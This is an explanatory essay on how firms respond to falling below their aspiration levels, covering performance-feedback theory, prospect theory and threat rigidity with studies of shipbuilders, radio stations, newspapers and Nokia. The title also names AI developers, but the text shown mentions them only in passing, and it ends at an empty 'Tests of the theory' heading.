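# When firms fall below their aspiration levels: risk-taking, rigidity and the case of AI developers

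## What does it mean for a firm to fall below its aspiration level?

A firm's aspiration level is the level of performance that its decision makers treat as the boundary between success and failure. When performance is below that level, the difference is called the shortfall. A large body of management research studies how firms respond to shortfalls. Performance-feedback theory holds that firms change course and take risks according to how their performance compares with their aspiration levels. The theory descends from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, a 1963 book by the organizational scholars Richard Cyert and James March.

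Researchers still disagree about whether a shortfall leads a firm to take more risk or less. Suppose two shipbuilders each aim for a 10% return on equity and earn 4%. One borrows money and doubles the size of its yard. The other cancels its investment plans and waits. The behavioral theory of the firm and prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose when they face losses, predict the first response. Research on threat rigidity, the tendency under threat to consider less information, centralize control and rely on familiar responses, predicts the second. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006), a study of Japanese shipbuilders, reviews the earlier evidence and identifies only six studies in which a shortfall affected risk-taking, with four pointing to an increase and two to a decrease. The same question arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models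 at or near the highest level of capability, when a rival moves ahead of them.

Risk-taking here means choosing an action whose outcomes are more uncertain and may include serious loss. Expanding a shipyard is risky in this sense because demand for ships swings widely and a yard's machinery is specialized and hard to move. The Japanese firms also honored lifetime employment guarantees, so they could not easily lay off workers hired for a boom once it ended.

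Slack means resources beyond what the firm needs to keep operating, such as idle cash. Two firms with the same shortfall can have very different amounts of slack, so one may be much closer than the other to the survival point, the level of performance or resources below which a firm would fail. Slack differs from size, though larger firms often have more of it. Audia and Greve used the number of employees to indicate a firm's total resources, and a shipbuilder with tens of thousands of workers may still have no money to spare.

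### Comparison with the firm's own past

A historical aspiration comes from the firm's own past performance. Researchers usually model it as a running average that gives recent results more weight than old ones:

A(t) = αA(t−1) + (1−α)P(t)

P(t) is performance in period t, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the old aspiration. A(t) is the aspiration the firm holds once the results of period t are in, and it judges the next period's results against it. (Some authors date the aspiration by the year in which the firm uses it, and then last year's performance appears in the formula.)

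Suppose a firm is used to a 10% return and then earns 4%, a shortfall of 6 points. With α = 0.3, its new aspiration is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8%. If it earns 4% again, the shortfall is only 1.8 points, although its return has not improved. After another year at 4%, the shortfall is about half a point. With α = 0.9, the aspiration would have dropped only to 9.4% after the first year, and a firm that kept earning 4% would stay well below its aspiration for years.

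Audia and Greve could not observe α, so they tried different values and kept the ones that best fit the shipbuilders' behavior: 0.1 for return on equity, 0.2 for return on sales and 0.3 for return on assets. They took these low values as a sign that managers thought their industry too changeable for old results to be a useful guide. If that is right, a shortfall against the firm's own past performance is short-lived, and a firm that reacts to it must do so quickly.

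A historical shortfall therefore measures decline and has little to do with how well the firm is doing in absolute terms. A firm whose return slips from 30% to 20% has fallen short, while one that climbs from 1% to 2% has not. Henrich Greve told INSEAD (2020), his business school, that predicting a competitor's next move from its performance alone will fail most of the time, because every firm has its own aspiration level.

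### Comparison with other firms

A social aspiration is a performance target based on the performance of comparable firms. This definition leaves open which firms count as comparable, and whether the target is their average, a place in the ranking or the result of one specific rival.

Which firms fall short depends on the comparison they choose. Suppose five firms earn returns of 12, 7, 5, 4 and 2%. If each compares itself with the average of the other four, the bottom three fall short. If each aims for the median of 5%, only the bottom two do. If each aims to be first, four do. The firm that earns 4% meets its aspiration if it compares itself only with the firm that earns 2%. If the leader's return then rises from 12% to 22%, the firm that earns 7% falls below the average of its competitors, even though its own return hasn't changed and it still ranks second.

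Researchers have not settled on one way to compare a firm with others. *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination* (Luo and Shinkle, 2024) used the industry median, then repeated the analysis with the mean, with the top 25, 20, 10 and 5% of firms, and with the five firms closest in size. *What role does generic strategy play in how managers adapt their aspirations* (Ruckman and Blettner, 2022) found that managers of US airlines adjusted their aspirations more strongly to airlines with a similar strategy than to the industry as a whole or to a single direct rival. The shipbuilders in Audia and Greve's data seemed to ignore the industry average when deciding whether to expand, perhaps because shipyards differ so much from one another. Greve had earlier found strong effects of social aspirations among radio stations, which are far more alike.

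Rank also differs from an average in that somebody is always at the bottom of a ranking. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences in a mathematical model. Many agents, which could be managers in a firm or firms in an industry, each hold one option, such as a product design, with a payoff between 0 and 1. An agent keeps its option if its last payoff met the target and otherwise swaps it for a random new one. At the end of each period, every option has a probability q of getting a new random payoff, so a higher q means a more turbulent environment. Denrell and colleagues asked which target would give the highest average payoff in the long run if every agent held it.

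The best fixed target is 1/(1+√q), where q is the level of turbulence. It falls from 0.91 when q = 0.01 to 0.67 when q = 0.25, since there is little point in holding out for an excellent option that will soon lose its value. The best target relative to the average is the average itself, at any level of turbulence. For a rank target, where each agent wants to beat a share w of the group, the best w is 1 − 1/(1+√q), which rises with turbulence, from 0.09 to 0.33 in the same two cases. In calm conditions, the group therefore does best if everyone just tries to stay out of the bottom tenth. The worst performers keep drawing new options until they overtake someone else, who must then search in turn. This raises the performance needed to stay out of the bottom tenth, while most agents keep their good options.

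Ambitious rank targets do badly in this model because a share w of the agents falls short in every period, however well the group is doing, and an agent who draws at random can expect a payoff of only 0.5. If every agent aims for the top 5% and q = 0.01, Denrell and colleagues' formula gives an average payoff of about 0.52, compared with 0.91 at the best target. However, under some payoff distributions with rare, enormous successes, a high rank target does well in calm conditions, because a few huge winners make up for everyone else's failed draws. This exception matters for industries where successes follow that pattern. The model is also very simple, since agents learn nothing from earlier draws, their targets never move and none of them can go bankrupt. It is better evidence that rank targets sustain dissatisfaction than that any particular industry searches too much.

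### Putting the two comparisons together

Cyert and March combined both comparisons into one number, a weighted average of the firm's previous aspiration, its latest performance and the latest performance of comparable firms. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, pointed out that if comparable firms get most of the weight, the average implies that a firm that has beaten its industry for years aspires to do worse than it already does.

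Bromiley and Harris tested the blend against two alternatives. In the switching model, a firm below the industry average aims for that average, and a firm above it aims for 1.05 times its own last result. In the separate model, the historical and social aspirations each have their own effect. They used each version to explain R&D spending, the uncertainty of analysts' earnings forecasts and financial misrepresentation in US firms. Both alternatives explained these outcomes clearly better than the blend, and the separate model did somewhat better than the switching one. But the separate model does not explain what a firm does when it beats its rivals and falls short of its own past, or the reverse. Firms also pursue several goals at once, so a firm may be above its aspiration for profit and below its aspiration for growth in the same year. *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*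 (Audia and Greve, 2021) examines how firms deal with multiple goals.

### Managers also move the target

All of these formulas derive the target from past results and leave no room for managers to choose it. In *Setting the Bar*, Keum and Eggers (2018) argued that managers have reasons to raise the target, which helps attract money from lenders and investors, and reasons to lower it, which makes it easier to meet. They compared US firms' annual earnings forecasts from 2002 to 2012 (5,952 firm-years) with actual earnings, and treated a forecast as more aggressive the further it exceeded the result. Firms with more debt set more aggressive targets, as did firms with more of their shares held by large institutional investors, who tend to be patient about a miss. Firms with many small institutional owners, who sell quickly on bad news, set more cautious targets.

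The effects are modest. They estimate that firms with a debt ratio one standard deviation higher have targets about four cents per share higher relative to their results. The measure would also count a firm as ambitious if it missed a realistic forecast through bad luck. And forecasts are meant for investors, so Luo and Shinkle preferred the targets in executives' bonus plans, such as Apple's 2016 target of $215.6 billion in net sales. Using such targets from 388 US firms, they found that firms in more changeable industries gave less weight to their old aspiration and more to their latest results and those of comparable firms.

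Direct measurements like these are scarce. Luo and Shinkle knew of only eight earlier published studies that included them. Nearly all findings about shortfalls therefore rest on aspirations that researchers calculated themselves, and some firms that "fell short" in their data may have met the target their managers had in mind.

### Reading a slope below the aspiration

To find out how firms react, researchers subtract the aspiration from performance and split the difference into two variables. One holds the gap when the firm is above its aspiration and is zero otherwise. The other holds the gap when the firm is below and is zero otherwise. A regression then estimates a separate slope for each:

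risk = b₀ + b₁ × (P − A, if above) + b₂ × (P − A, if below) + other factors

The sign of b₂ is easy to misread because P − A is negative below the aspiration level and becomes more negative as results get worse. A positive b₂ therefore means that risk *falls* as the shortfall grows, as threat rigidity predicts. The behavioral theory of the firm and prospect theory predict a negative b₂, which means that risk rises with the shortfall.

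In the shipbuilding data, Audia and Greve estimated a b₂ of 0.938 for return on equity against its historical aspiration, with all firms pooled. A return 10 percentage points below the aspiration was associated with a drop of about 0.09 in their index of factory expansion, roughly a sixth of its standard deviation. Above the aspiration, the slope had the opposite sign. A single line through the whole range would have averaged the two slopes and might have shown no relationship, but most earlier studies of risk-taking had fitted one. Because b₂ is also an average across firms, it can obscure firms that move in opposite directions.

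### Change without risk, and risk without change

The meaning of a slope, whether positive or negative, depends on what the dependent variable measures. Many studies count changes, such as acquisitions or new products, and treat them as risks. Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015), in *Disentangling Risk and Change*, objected that either can occur without the other. A firm that switches from one commodity supplier to another has changed but taken on hardly any extra risk. It could switch all its suppliers, copy a competitor's well-tested routines and reorganize its service department, and still face much the same range of outcomes. Conversely, a firm in a fast-moving market can increase its risk by doing nothing.

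Kacperczyk and colleagues sorted earlier studies by what each had measured. They classified the shipyard expansions as change, because Audia and Greve had argued that expansion was risky but had not measured the risk. They classified R&D spending the same way. R&D money can fund something untried or another year of work on an existing product, and the total in the accounts looks the same. To measure risk itself, a study has to capture how widely outcomes vary, for example through the spread of a firm's returns. Kacperczyk and colleagues went on to measure risk and change separately in 3,225 mutual funds.

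## Why would a firm that falls short take bigger risks?

Two theories predict that a firm will take more risk after a shortfall. According to the behavioral theory of the firm, managers who miss a target search for a solution, and the search can lead them to options whose outcomes they can't predict well. According to prospect theory, people facing a certain loss often prefer a gamble that might erase it.

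### A missed target starts a search

Cyert and March assumed that managers cannot compare every possible course of action. Instead, a firm holds an aspiration level for each of its goals, such as profit or market share, and mostly leaves its routines alone while results stay above that level. When a result falls below it, managers treat the shortfall as a problem and look for a solution, a process Cyert and March called problemistic search.

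Managers begin the search near the symptom and near current practice. If sales have dropped, they look first at the sales department and at small variations on what it already does, such as a discount or a new advertisement. Cyert and March called this kind of search simple-minded, because managers assume that the cause of a problem lies close to where it appeared. But sales may have dropped because quality slipped at the factory.

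Managers consider options one at a time and accept the first that they expect to bring performance back to the aspiration level, even if a better one exists. If no option close to current practice looks good enough, or the one they choose disappoints, they widen the search to other departments and to less familiar products, technologies and markets.

Suppose a firm aims for a 10% return and earns 4%. Switching to cheaper suppliers would raise its return to between 5 and 6%, and raising prices would bring it to between 3 and 9%. Managers reject both options because they expect neither to reach 10%. They keep looking and find a new market to enter, with an even chance of a 25% return or a 3% loss. The average return is 11%, so they enter it. If the firm had aimed for only 5%, they would have switched suppliers and stopped looking.

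The managers in this example don't enjoy risk. Cyert and March even described firms as avoiding uncertainty. In their account, managers prefer reacting to recent results over forecasting, and they use contracts and industry conventions to make their surroundings more predictable. The managers here took a bigger risk because they had to search outside the business they knew. They had years of records about suppliers and prices but none about the new market.

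However, a distant option is not always a risky one. Kacperczyk and colleagues point out that Cyert and March made their predictions about change without mentioning risk, and that later researchers added it. A wider search can also end in a cut. Cyert and March expected it to reach departments that are poorly placed to defend themselves, such as a research department whose contribution to profit is hard to show. (They also described research that successful firms pay for out of slack, which does not depend on a shortfall at all.)

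The search may also end early, because poor results lower the aspiration level. Once the level drops below 5%, the firm in the example could reach it by switching to cheaper suppliers. The theory therefore predicts risky choices mainly when a shortfall is too large for familiar remedies and lasts long enough for managers to discover this.

### Gains and losses from a reference point

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how individuals choose between gambles. They proposed that people see each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now. The standard economic theory of the time held that people judge a gamble by the total wealth it could leave them with.

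In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 80% of participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses 3,200 on average.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman gave a formula for the value that a person attaches to an outcome x:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

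v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent and the loss factor of 2.25 were median estimates from an experiment with 25 graduate students. The exponent is below 1, so each additional unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before.

A person choosing between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing takes the gamble, because losing 100 feels less than twice as bad as losing 50. The sure loss has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70. Losing 100 has a value of about −129, so an even chance of it has a value of about −65. With gains of the same size, the sure 50 has a value of about 31 and the gamble about 29, so the person takes the sure gain.

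The loss factor does not affect this choice, since it multiplies both options equally. It matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. A person with these parameters would turn down an even chance of winning or losing 100, and would need a possible gain of about 251 to accept. This reluctance is called loss aversion. Management scholars, including Kacperczyk and colleagues, often give it as the reason for risk-taking below the aspiration level, but on its own it makes people more cautious. In the formula, people gamble over losses because of the exponent.

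Researchers apply the theory to firms by treating the aspiration level as the reference point. Suppose a firm can either earn a certain 4% or accept an even chance of a 10% return or a 2% loss. If its managers aim for 10%, the certain 4% counts as a loss of 6 points, while the gamble offers an even chance of losing 12 points or nothing, so they gamble. If they compare the firm only with a competitor that earns 2%, the same 4% counts as a gain of 2 points and the gamble could put them 4 points behind, so they take the certain return.

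The exponent is so close to 1 that it produces only a mild preference for gambling. A person choosing between losing 50 for certain and possibly losing 100 would accept at most a 54% chance of the larger loss. The exponent also doesn't explain the choice of the 92% who risked losing 4,000, since the sure loss of 3,000 is slightly better under the formula above.

The rest of the explanation is probability weighting. In the 1992 version of the theory, people treat an 80% chance of a loss as if it were about 67%, which makes the gamble more attractive. They treat small chances of a loss as larger than they are, which makes the gamble less attractive. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 gets a value of about −109, so a sure loss of 50 looks much better. Managers who behave this way might gamble to close a shortfall and still reject a plan with a small chance of bankrupting the firm. This is one reason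 researchers also consider the firm's distance to the survival point.

### Replications and challenges

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from the original 1979 experiments, with the amounts converted to local currencies. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, although some effects were smaller than in 1979.

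Not everyone chooses as prospect theory predicts, though. *Unfinished business* (2023), a meta-analysis of research on how firms respond to performance feedback, notes that between 58 and 92% of participants in the original experiments did. It also cites Gächter and colleagues (2022), who found loss aversion in 71% of people making risky choices, and more loss aversion among people with higher incomes and greater wealth. Executives are wealthy, so an average taken from students may not apply to them.

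Recent criticism is more about what causes the pattern than whether it exists. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea showed participants sets of 100 boxes containing amounts of money. In the risky version, one randomly drawn box determined the payment. In the other version, participants received the average of all the boxes, so there was no risk. Participants made much the same errors in both versions, and Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is difficulty in working out what a complicated option is worth. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied that many participants had misunderstood the instructions, and that the similarity was largely due to those participants.

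If Oprea is right, a firm with good analysts might avoid the errors seen in the laboratory, or it might make worse ones, since entering a new market is much harder to value than a set of boxes.

### Where the two theories disagree

Prospect theory describes a person who is given a set of options and gambles because the safe one looks like a loss. In the behavioral theory of the firm, a firm must first search for options, and it takes a risk because the safe ones it has found do not solve the problem.

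The two theories therefore disagree about the choice between a certain loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. Prospect theory predicts that people will take the gamble. But if the aspiration level is zero, both options fall short of it on average, so the managers Cyert and March describe would reject both and keep searching. They would also accept a risky plan that meets the target on average, even if prospect theory predicts that they would refuse it because of the possible loss.

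The two theories also describe different decision makers. Kahneman and Tversky studied individuals who chose alone between gambles with stated odds. Cyert and March described organizations in which departments pursue different goals and routines determine who looks for solutions and where.

Both theories use a reference point, which has made them easy to combine. In prospect theory it is usually the status quo, but Kahneman and Tversky allowed that people sometimes judge outcomes against an expectation or aspiration. They also noted that a person who has not yet come to terms with a loss may accept gambles they would otherwise reject. In Cyert and March's theory, the reference point comes from the firm's past and from comparable firms, and it changes as new results come in.

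The two processes can also operate one after the other. According to Kacperczyk and colleagues, an earlier study by Greve treated research spending as a result of search, and launching new products as a decision that also depends on managers' willingness to take risks. A firm that falls short could therefore come up with many new ideas that its managers are unwilling to risk using.

### From individuals to organizations

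Researchers have often used prospect theory to explain the behavior of whole firms. Kacperczyk and colleagues object that this assumes, without testing it, that a firm responds to a shortfall as a person responds to a loss. A firm can miss its target without any particular manager losing anything. They propose that people take risks when their own position is in danger, and that organizations make changes when the organization has a problem.

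They could test this with data on US mutual funds from 1980 to 2006, because fund managers face two comparisons. The first is with similar funds in the same company, and it can affect a manager's bonus and job. One manager told them of this internal ranking, "If you are at the bottom, then you better prepare to move." The second is with similar funds at other companies, and it indicates whether the company has a problem in the market.

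Kacperczyk and colleagues used three measures of risk, all based on how much a fund's returns varied, and three measures of change: how much the fund traded, how far it altered the concentration of its holdings and how far it altered its sales fees. Funds that did worse than others in the same company went on to take more risk on all three measures, while funds that did worse than those at other companies made more changes on all three. Underperforming other companies' funds also seemed at first to increase the total variation in returns, with a slope of −0.81, but the slope was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once the analysis included the comparison inside the company.

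The link between poor internal standing and risk was stronger during recessions, when a dismissed manager would struggle to find another job. This supports the idea that personal consequences matter, but it doesn't show that the managers were following prospect theory, since someone who expects to be fired has little to lose by taking a risk. Kacperczyk and colleagues also fitted a single slope to funds above and below the average of their peers, so they couldn't test whether the slope differs between the two sides, as prospect theory predicts.

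Risky change, such as a move into the shares of smaller companies, was highest among managers who trailed inside their company but beat funds elsewhere. This contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that it would be highest among managers who trailed in both comparisons.

The objection is strongest for decisions made by someone whose career does not depend on the firm's overall results, and weaker for those made by chief executives. Kacperczyk and colleagues concede that comparisons with other companies can have personal consequences for top executives, and these executives approve a firm's largest risks. *Unfinished business* combined 205 studies and found that decision makers' experience in the job and their expertise influenced how firms responded to performance below the aspiration level.

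### Radio stations that changed format

The best-known evidence that firms act on a shortfall comes from Greve's 1998 study of US radio stations, *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change*. Greve used data on stations' market shares and format changes to test Cyert and March's theory (INSEAD, *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change*, 2020). A station's format is its type of programming, such as country music or news. Changing it means giving up some of the current audience in the hope of attracting a larger one.

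Greve calculated a historical and a social aspiration for each station and estimated how the probability of a format change varied with performance above and below each of them. He predicted that stations would become less likely to change as performance improved, and that this effect would be stronger above the aspiration level than below it. Sakhartov and Folta (2013), in *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, reproduce his estimates, which come from 16,294 observations:

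| Aspiration | Slope above | Slope below |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | −0.168 | −0.054 |
| Social | −0.187 | −0.048 |

All four slopes are negative, so stations became more likely to change format as they fell further below either aspiration level. This is the opposite of what Audia and Greve later found for shipyard expansion. But this response was weak. The odds of a format change rose by about 6% for each unit that performance fell further below the historical aspiration level, and fell by about 15% for each unit that it rose further above. The slopes above the aspiration level were three to four times as steep as those below.

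Drawing on a range of studies, Greve (2003) describes the same asymmetry, in which successful organizations quickly reduce their rate of change while unsuccessful ones raise theirs only slowly. The simple version of the behavioral theory does not explain this, since it predicts that firms begin searching seriously when they fall below their aspiration level. There is therefore stronger evidence that success keeps firms from changing than that failure makes them take bigger risks.

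A format change is more clearly a risk than many of the changes that researchers have counted as risks. Romeo and Dick (2005), in *The Effect of Format Changes and Ownership Consolidation on Radio Station Outcomes*, found that format changes often improved a station's performance, but their success varied widely by format. Greve's radio study also separated riskier changes from less risky ones. Kacperczyk and colleagues praise the study for this, and classify a switch to a satellite-supplied format as mere change and the adoption of an innovative format as risky change. Greve's study is one of the four in Audia and Greve's review that pointed to more risk-taking.

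Sakhartov and Folta question whether aspirations played any part in Greve's result. They simulated agents who have no aspiration level and choose whichever of five strategies has the highest expected utility, which they estimate from past incomes. Each of the 200 runs had 100 agents and 30 periods. Sakhartov and Folta then calculated "aspirations" for these agents from their past incomes, as Greve had done for the stations, and fitted his model. As in Greve's results, all four slopes were negative, and they were steeper above the aspiration level than below it. An agent with a poor income tends to expect little from its current strategy and to switch, which looks the same as a response to a missed target.

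The simulation shows that Greve's pattern does not prove that firms use aspiration levels, but it produced a much smaller asymmetry than Greve found. The simulated slope was only about 12% steeper above the historical aspiration than below it (−11.2 versus −10.0), while Greve's was about three times as steep above it. Sakhartov and Folta recommend that researchers also measure how much a firm could expect to gain by switching, for example by comparing the expected audiences of the formats available to a radio station. This would help to distinguish stations that were reacting to a missed target from those that had found a better format.

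## Why would a firm that falls short freeze instead?

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed threat-rigidity theory in a 1981 paper that covered individuals, groups and organizations. Amabile and Conti (1999) summarize the paper's definition of a threat as an outside event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests.

### How a threat leads back to habit

In the theory, a threat first causes stress and anxiety. People under stress pay attention to fewer things, consult fewer sources and rely more on what they already believe. Urgent messages can also arrive faster than executives can deal with them, which gives executives another reason to ignore the unfamiliar ones. Meanwhile, senior executives take back decisions they used to delegate, enforce rules more strictly and watch spending more closely. A small group with little new information then makes most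 of the decisions, and it tends to choose the response the organization has practiced most.

Suppose a furniture maker's largest customer threatens to leave. The chief executive cancels the weekly meeting with the sales staff and works out a response with two colleagues, using their usual price comparisons. They offer a discount because a discount kept another customer a few years ago. But the drivers, whom nobody consulted, know that this customer is unhappy about late deliveries.

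Cyert and March also expected managers to try familiar remedies first. If those remedies fail, problemistic search theory predicts that managers will search more widely, while threat-rigidity theory predicts that they will narrow their attention even more, because the failure increases the threat. The two predictions should therefore differ more clearly when a shortfall is deep and lasting than when it is small.

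Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of Staw and colleagues' paper for practitioners, explains that whether a threat makes a group rigid depends on where the group thinks the threat comes from. Staw and colleagues predicted that a group that blames an outside cause and expects to prevail will unite behind its leaders and ignore dissent. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, cohesion falls, leaders lose support and control loosens. An executive team might therefore become rigid if it blames a shortfall on a recession, but start arguing about strategy if it blames bad management.

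Staw and colleagues also offered a new explanation of groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way close-knit groups suppress doubts. All of Janis's cases involved an external threat, so the threat may have produced the uniformity that he attributed to cohesion. Under Janis's theory, making a group more cohesive should worsen its decisions, but Staw and colleagues cited an experiment in which it did not.

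Staw and colleagues built their argument from earlier research and collected no new data. According to Psych Safety, most of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s, and the studies used overlapping but different ideas of threat and control. Staw and colleagues acknowledged that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Applying findings about individuals to organizations is especially uncertain, since a person who panics over a puzzle may have little in common with a company that centralizes its budget.

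A shortfall is also not necessarily a threat. A firm that aims for a 10% return and earns 9% has missed its target, but few of its managers will expect serious harm. *Coping with the Threat* (Wang, Zhang and Qu, 2026) examined whether bad results make people feel threatened, using a scenario experiment and a field study with three rounds of data. Supervisors who received negative performance feedback from their directors felt more threatened, and this led them to put the bottom line ahead of other priorities. The effect was stronger in more competitive workplaces. These findings support the link between bad results and a sense of threat for individual supervisors, but they don't show that a whole firm responds the same way.

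### When habit helps and when it harms

Falling back on habit can be the right response to a familiar threat, because the habit has probably worked before and an organization that concentrates on it can act quickly. A shipbuilder that has survived several slumps in demand may do well to repeat what it did last time. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) object that later researchers associated threat rigidity mainly with bad outcomes, a connection Staw and colleagues never intended.

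Habitual responses do harm when a threat is of a new kind and earlier lessons no longer apply, because they use up time and money while the danger grows. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a 2014 review by Plotnick and Turoff, similarly argues that in emergency management, learned responses sometimes work but often do harm when a threat is large, new and unforeseen.

Managers have to decide which kind of threat they face before they know how it will turn out. If stress has already narrowed their attention, they are likely to notice how a new threat resembles an old one and miss the differences. The theory therefore predicts that managers will be worst at recognizing a new threat when they most need to recognize it.

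### Caution is different from freezing

A firm that cancels its investments after a bad year may have frozen, or its managers may have weighed their options and decided to play safe. The psychologist Lola Lopes offered an explanation of this deliberate caution in *Between Hope and Fear* (1987). She argued that some people mostly want to avoid the worst outcomes, a motive she called security, while others are more attracted by the best ones. Everyone also has an aspiration level, which depends on the situation. People who are below it still want security, which may conflict with their desire to reach it.

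Lopes later developed a mathematical version with Gregg Oden. In a simplified form, for a choice with two possible outcomes, a person who cares about security values a gamble like this:

security value = worse outcome + (probability of the better outcome)² × (difference between the outcomes)

Squaring the probability makes the better outcome count for less than it would in an ordinary average. The firm from the discussion of prospect theory could earn a certain 4% or accept an even chance of a 10% return or a 2% loss. Both options average 4%, but the gamble has a security value of only −2 + 0.5² × 12 = 1, compared with 4 for the certain return. If the managers aim for 10%, only the gamble can reach their target, and it has a 50% chance of doing so. Their decision depends on whether they care more about security or about reaching the target.

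If managers aim for 15%, neither option can reach the target, so it gives them no reason to gamble, and a manager who values security takes the certain 4%. Prospect theory predicts that they gamble in both cases. Lopes's theory can therefore explain why a firm far below its aspiration level might retreat, without assuming stress or loss of information.

Caution and freezing can look the same in a firm's accounts. Cautious managers may have consulted widely and rejected a bold plan because it could ruin the firm, while managers who freeze may never have considered the plan at all. Audia and Greve found that small shipbuilders cut investment after a shortfall, but the figures could not show whether their managers had been cautious or had frozen.

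The difference between caution and freezing is easiest to see when the familiar course has become dangerous. A cautious firm would try to change course, while a frozen one would carry on and could end up taking a very large risk without deciding to.

### Newspapers that spent heavily and changed little

A firm can freeze without spending less. Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of how newspapers responded to digital media, distinguishes two kinds of rigidity. Resource rigidity is a failure to change where the money goes, and routine rigidity is a failure to change how the organization uses it.

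At first, the newspapers had little reason to invest online. Their readers and advertisers were used to print, and the new medium brought in hardly any money. They invested heavily once their managers saw digital media as a threat to the existing business. But the same sense of threat also made their routines more rigid. Managers took tighter control of the online ventures and allowed less experimentation, and the websites largely reproduced the printed newspaper.

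Researchers would have classified these newspapers as bold if they measured only investment, or as rigid if they looked only at how the newspapers worked. Studies that use R&D spending to measure risk-taking have the same problem.

Gilbert's findings also make it hard to recommend simply reducing the sense of threat, since the newspapers might not have invested without it. His follow-up study of one newspaper organization, *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit*, describes a paradox in which firms typically ignore the opportunities in a radical change until they see it as a threat, and then the threat can make them more rigid. The newspaper's experience suggested that a separate digital unit could help, because the unit could treat digital publishing as an opportunity while the rest of the organization still saw it as a threat.

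These are detailed studies of a few organizations in one industry. They show that bold spending and rigid routines can occur together, but they can't show how often this happens.

### Nokia after the iPhone

Nokia had 49% of the world smartphone market in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. By 2010, Nokia's share had fallen to 34% and Apple's had risen from 3% to 16%. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) investigated why Nokia failed to produce a phone that could compete. They conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They asked people at different levels about the same events and checked their accounts against press reports and confidential company documents.

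Nokia had fairly good specifications for the iPhone about a year before its launch, and its chief executive raised the lack of touch screens in every executive meeting. Top managers feared Apple and Google, and also investors, who might punish them for a single bad quarter. They put intense pressure on the people below them to deliver touch-screen phones quickly, but didn't reveal how serious they thought the threat was, partly because they worried about sales and morale.

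Most middle managers were much less worried about Apple. Some thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, and Nokia's sales still looked healthy. These managers feared their superiors and colleagues in other units. Several senior executives had a reputation for aggression, and one had reportedly pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Frequent reorganizations forced people to reapply for their jobs. One software executive lost responsibilities after saying a schedule was impossible, because somebody else always promised to meet it.

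As a result, the reports that reached the top were too optimistic. One middle manager remembered a supervisor who had the data points on a chart changed to look better, then presented the chart to senior executives. A software unit that expected to miss a deadline stayed silent, hoping another unit would admit to a delay first. One top manager recalled that phones came out a year or two late, though in meetings people always said they were a month or two from completion. If a phone seems to be a month away, nobody starts a software improvement that would take six months. Nokia's top managers also knew too little about software to judge progress from a prototype themselves.

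Nokia therefore kept putting people and money into new phones, with 40 to 50 product programs a year, and neglected Symbian, its main smartphone operating system. Developers patched Symbian to suit each new model, which made it even harder to modernize. Nokia's first touch-screen phone, the 5800, sold well in 2008 but arrived about a year and a half late. One top manager called the N97, which was supposed to beat the iPhone in 2009, a "total fiasco". Repeated delays to its successor, the N8, led the company to look for a new chief executive. The man it hired decided to buy software from outside and formed an alliance with Microsoft in 2011. Microsoft acquired the phone business in 2013.

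Nokia's behavior fits the prediction of threat-rigidity theory, since the company stuck to a familiar course when it faced a new kind of competitor. But Vuori and Huy reject the theory's explanation that narrow thinking at the top caused the rigidity. In their view, top managers understood the market and made reasonable decisions based on false information about what their own company could do. The theory also assumes that the whole organization perceives the same threat, whereas at Nokia the people who feared Apple were not the people who had to build the response.

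This may understate the top managers' responsibility. They favored subordinates who brought good news, and one admitted that they believed the promises partly because the alternative was "horrible". That seems very similar to the restricted use of information that Staw and colleagues described, even if much of the restriction occurred at lower levels of the firm.

Another weakness is that the interviewees already knew about the collapse, and it is more comfortable to blame fear of one's boss than one's own bad judgment. The researchers did find some evidence of fear from before the collapse, including a 2007 news article and personal notes that two employees wrote between 2005 and 2007. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 managers who had worked at Nokia during the period. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them agreed with the main points.

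Fear alone can't explain the decline either. Interviewees described Nokia's chairman as especially frightening, but he had been chief executive from 1992 to 2006, including years when Nokia dominated the industry. Vuori and Huy suggest that there was similar, though less extreme, fear at Apple under Steve Jobs. They think Apple differed because Jobs understood the technology too well for his subordinates to mislead him about it.

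The case also shows that a threat can come before a shortfall. In 2007 Nokia launched the N95, its most profitable phone ever. A researcher who compared the company's profits with its earlier profits would probably have found no shortfall when its managers were most alarmed by the iPhone.

Nokia later became less rigid. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) reports on a later study by Vuori and Huy, who used 120 interviews to examine how the board helped the company change direction after years of difficulties. The board introduced new norms for discussions with top managers, asked for many strategic options where there had been a single plan, and encouraged the managers to look at data that contradicted their instincts. By then Nokia was in much deeper trouble than in 2007, so a growing threat doesn't always keep narrowing the options a firm considers.

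### Tests of the theory

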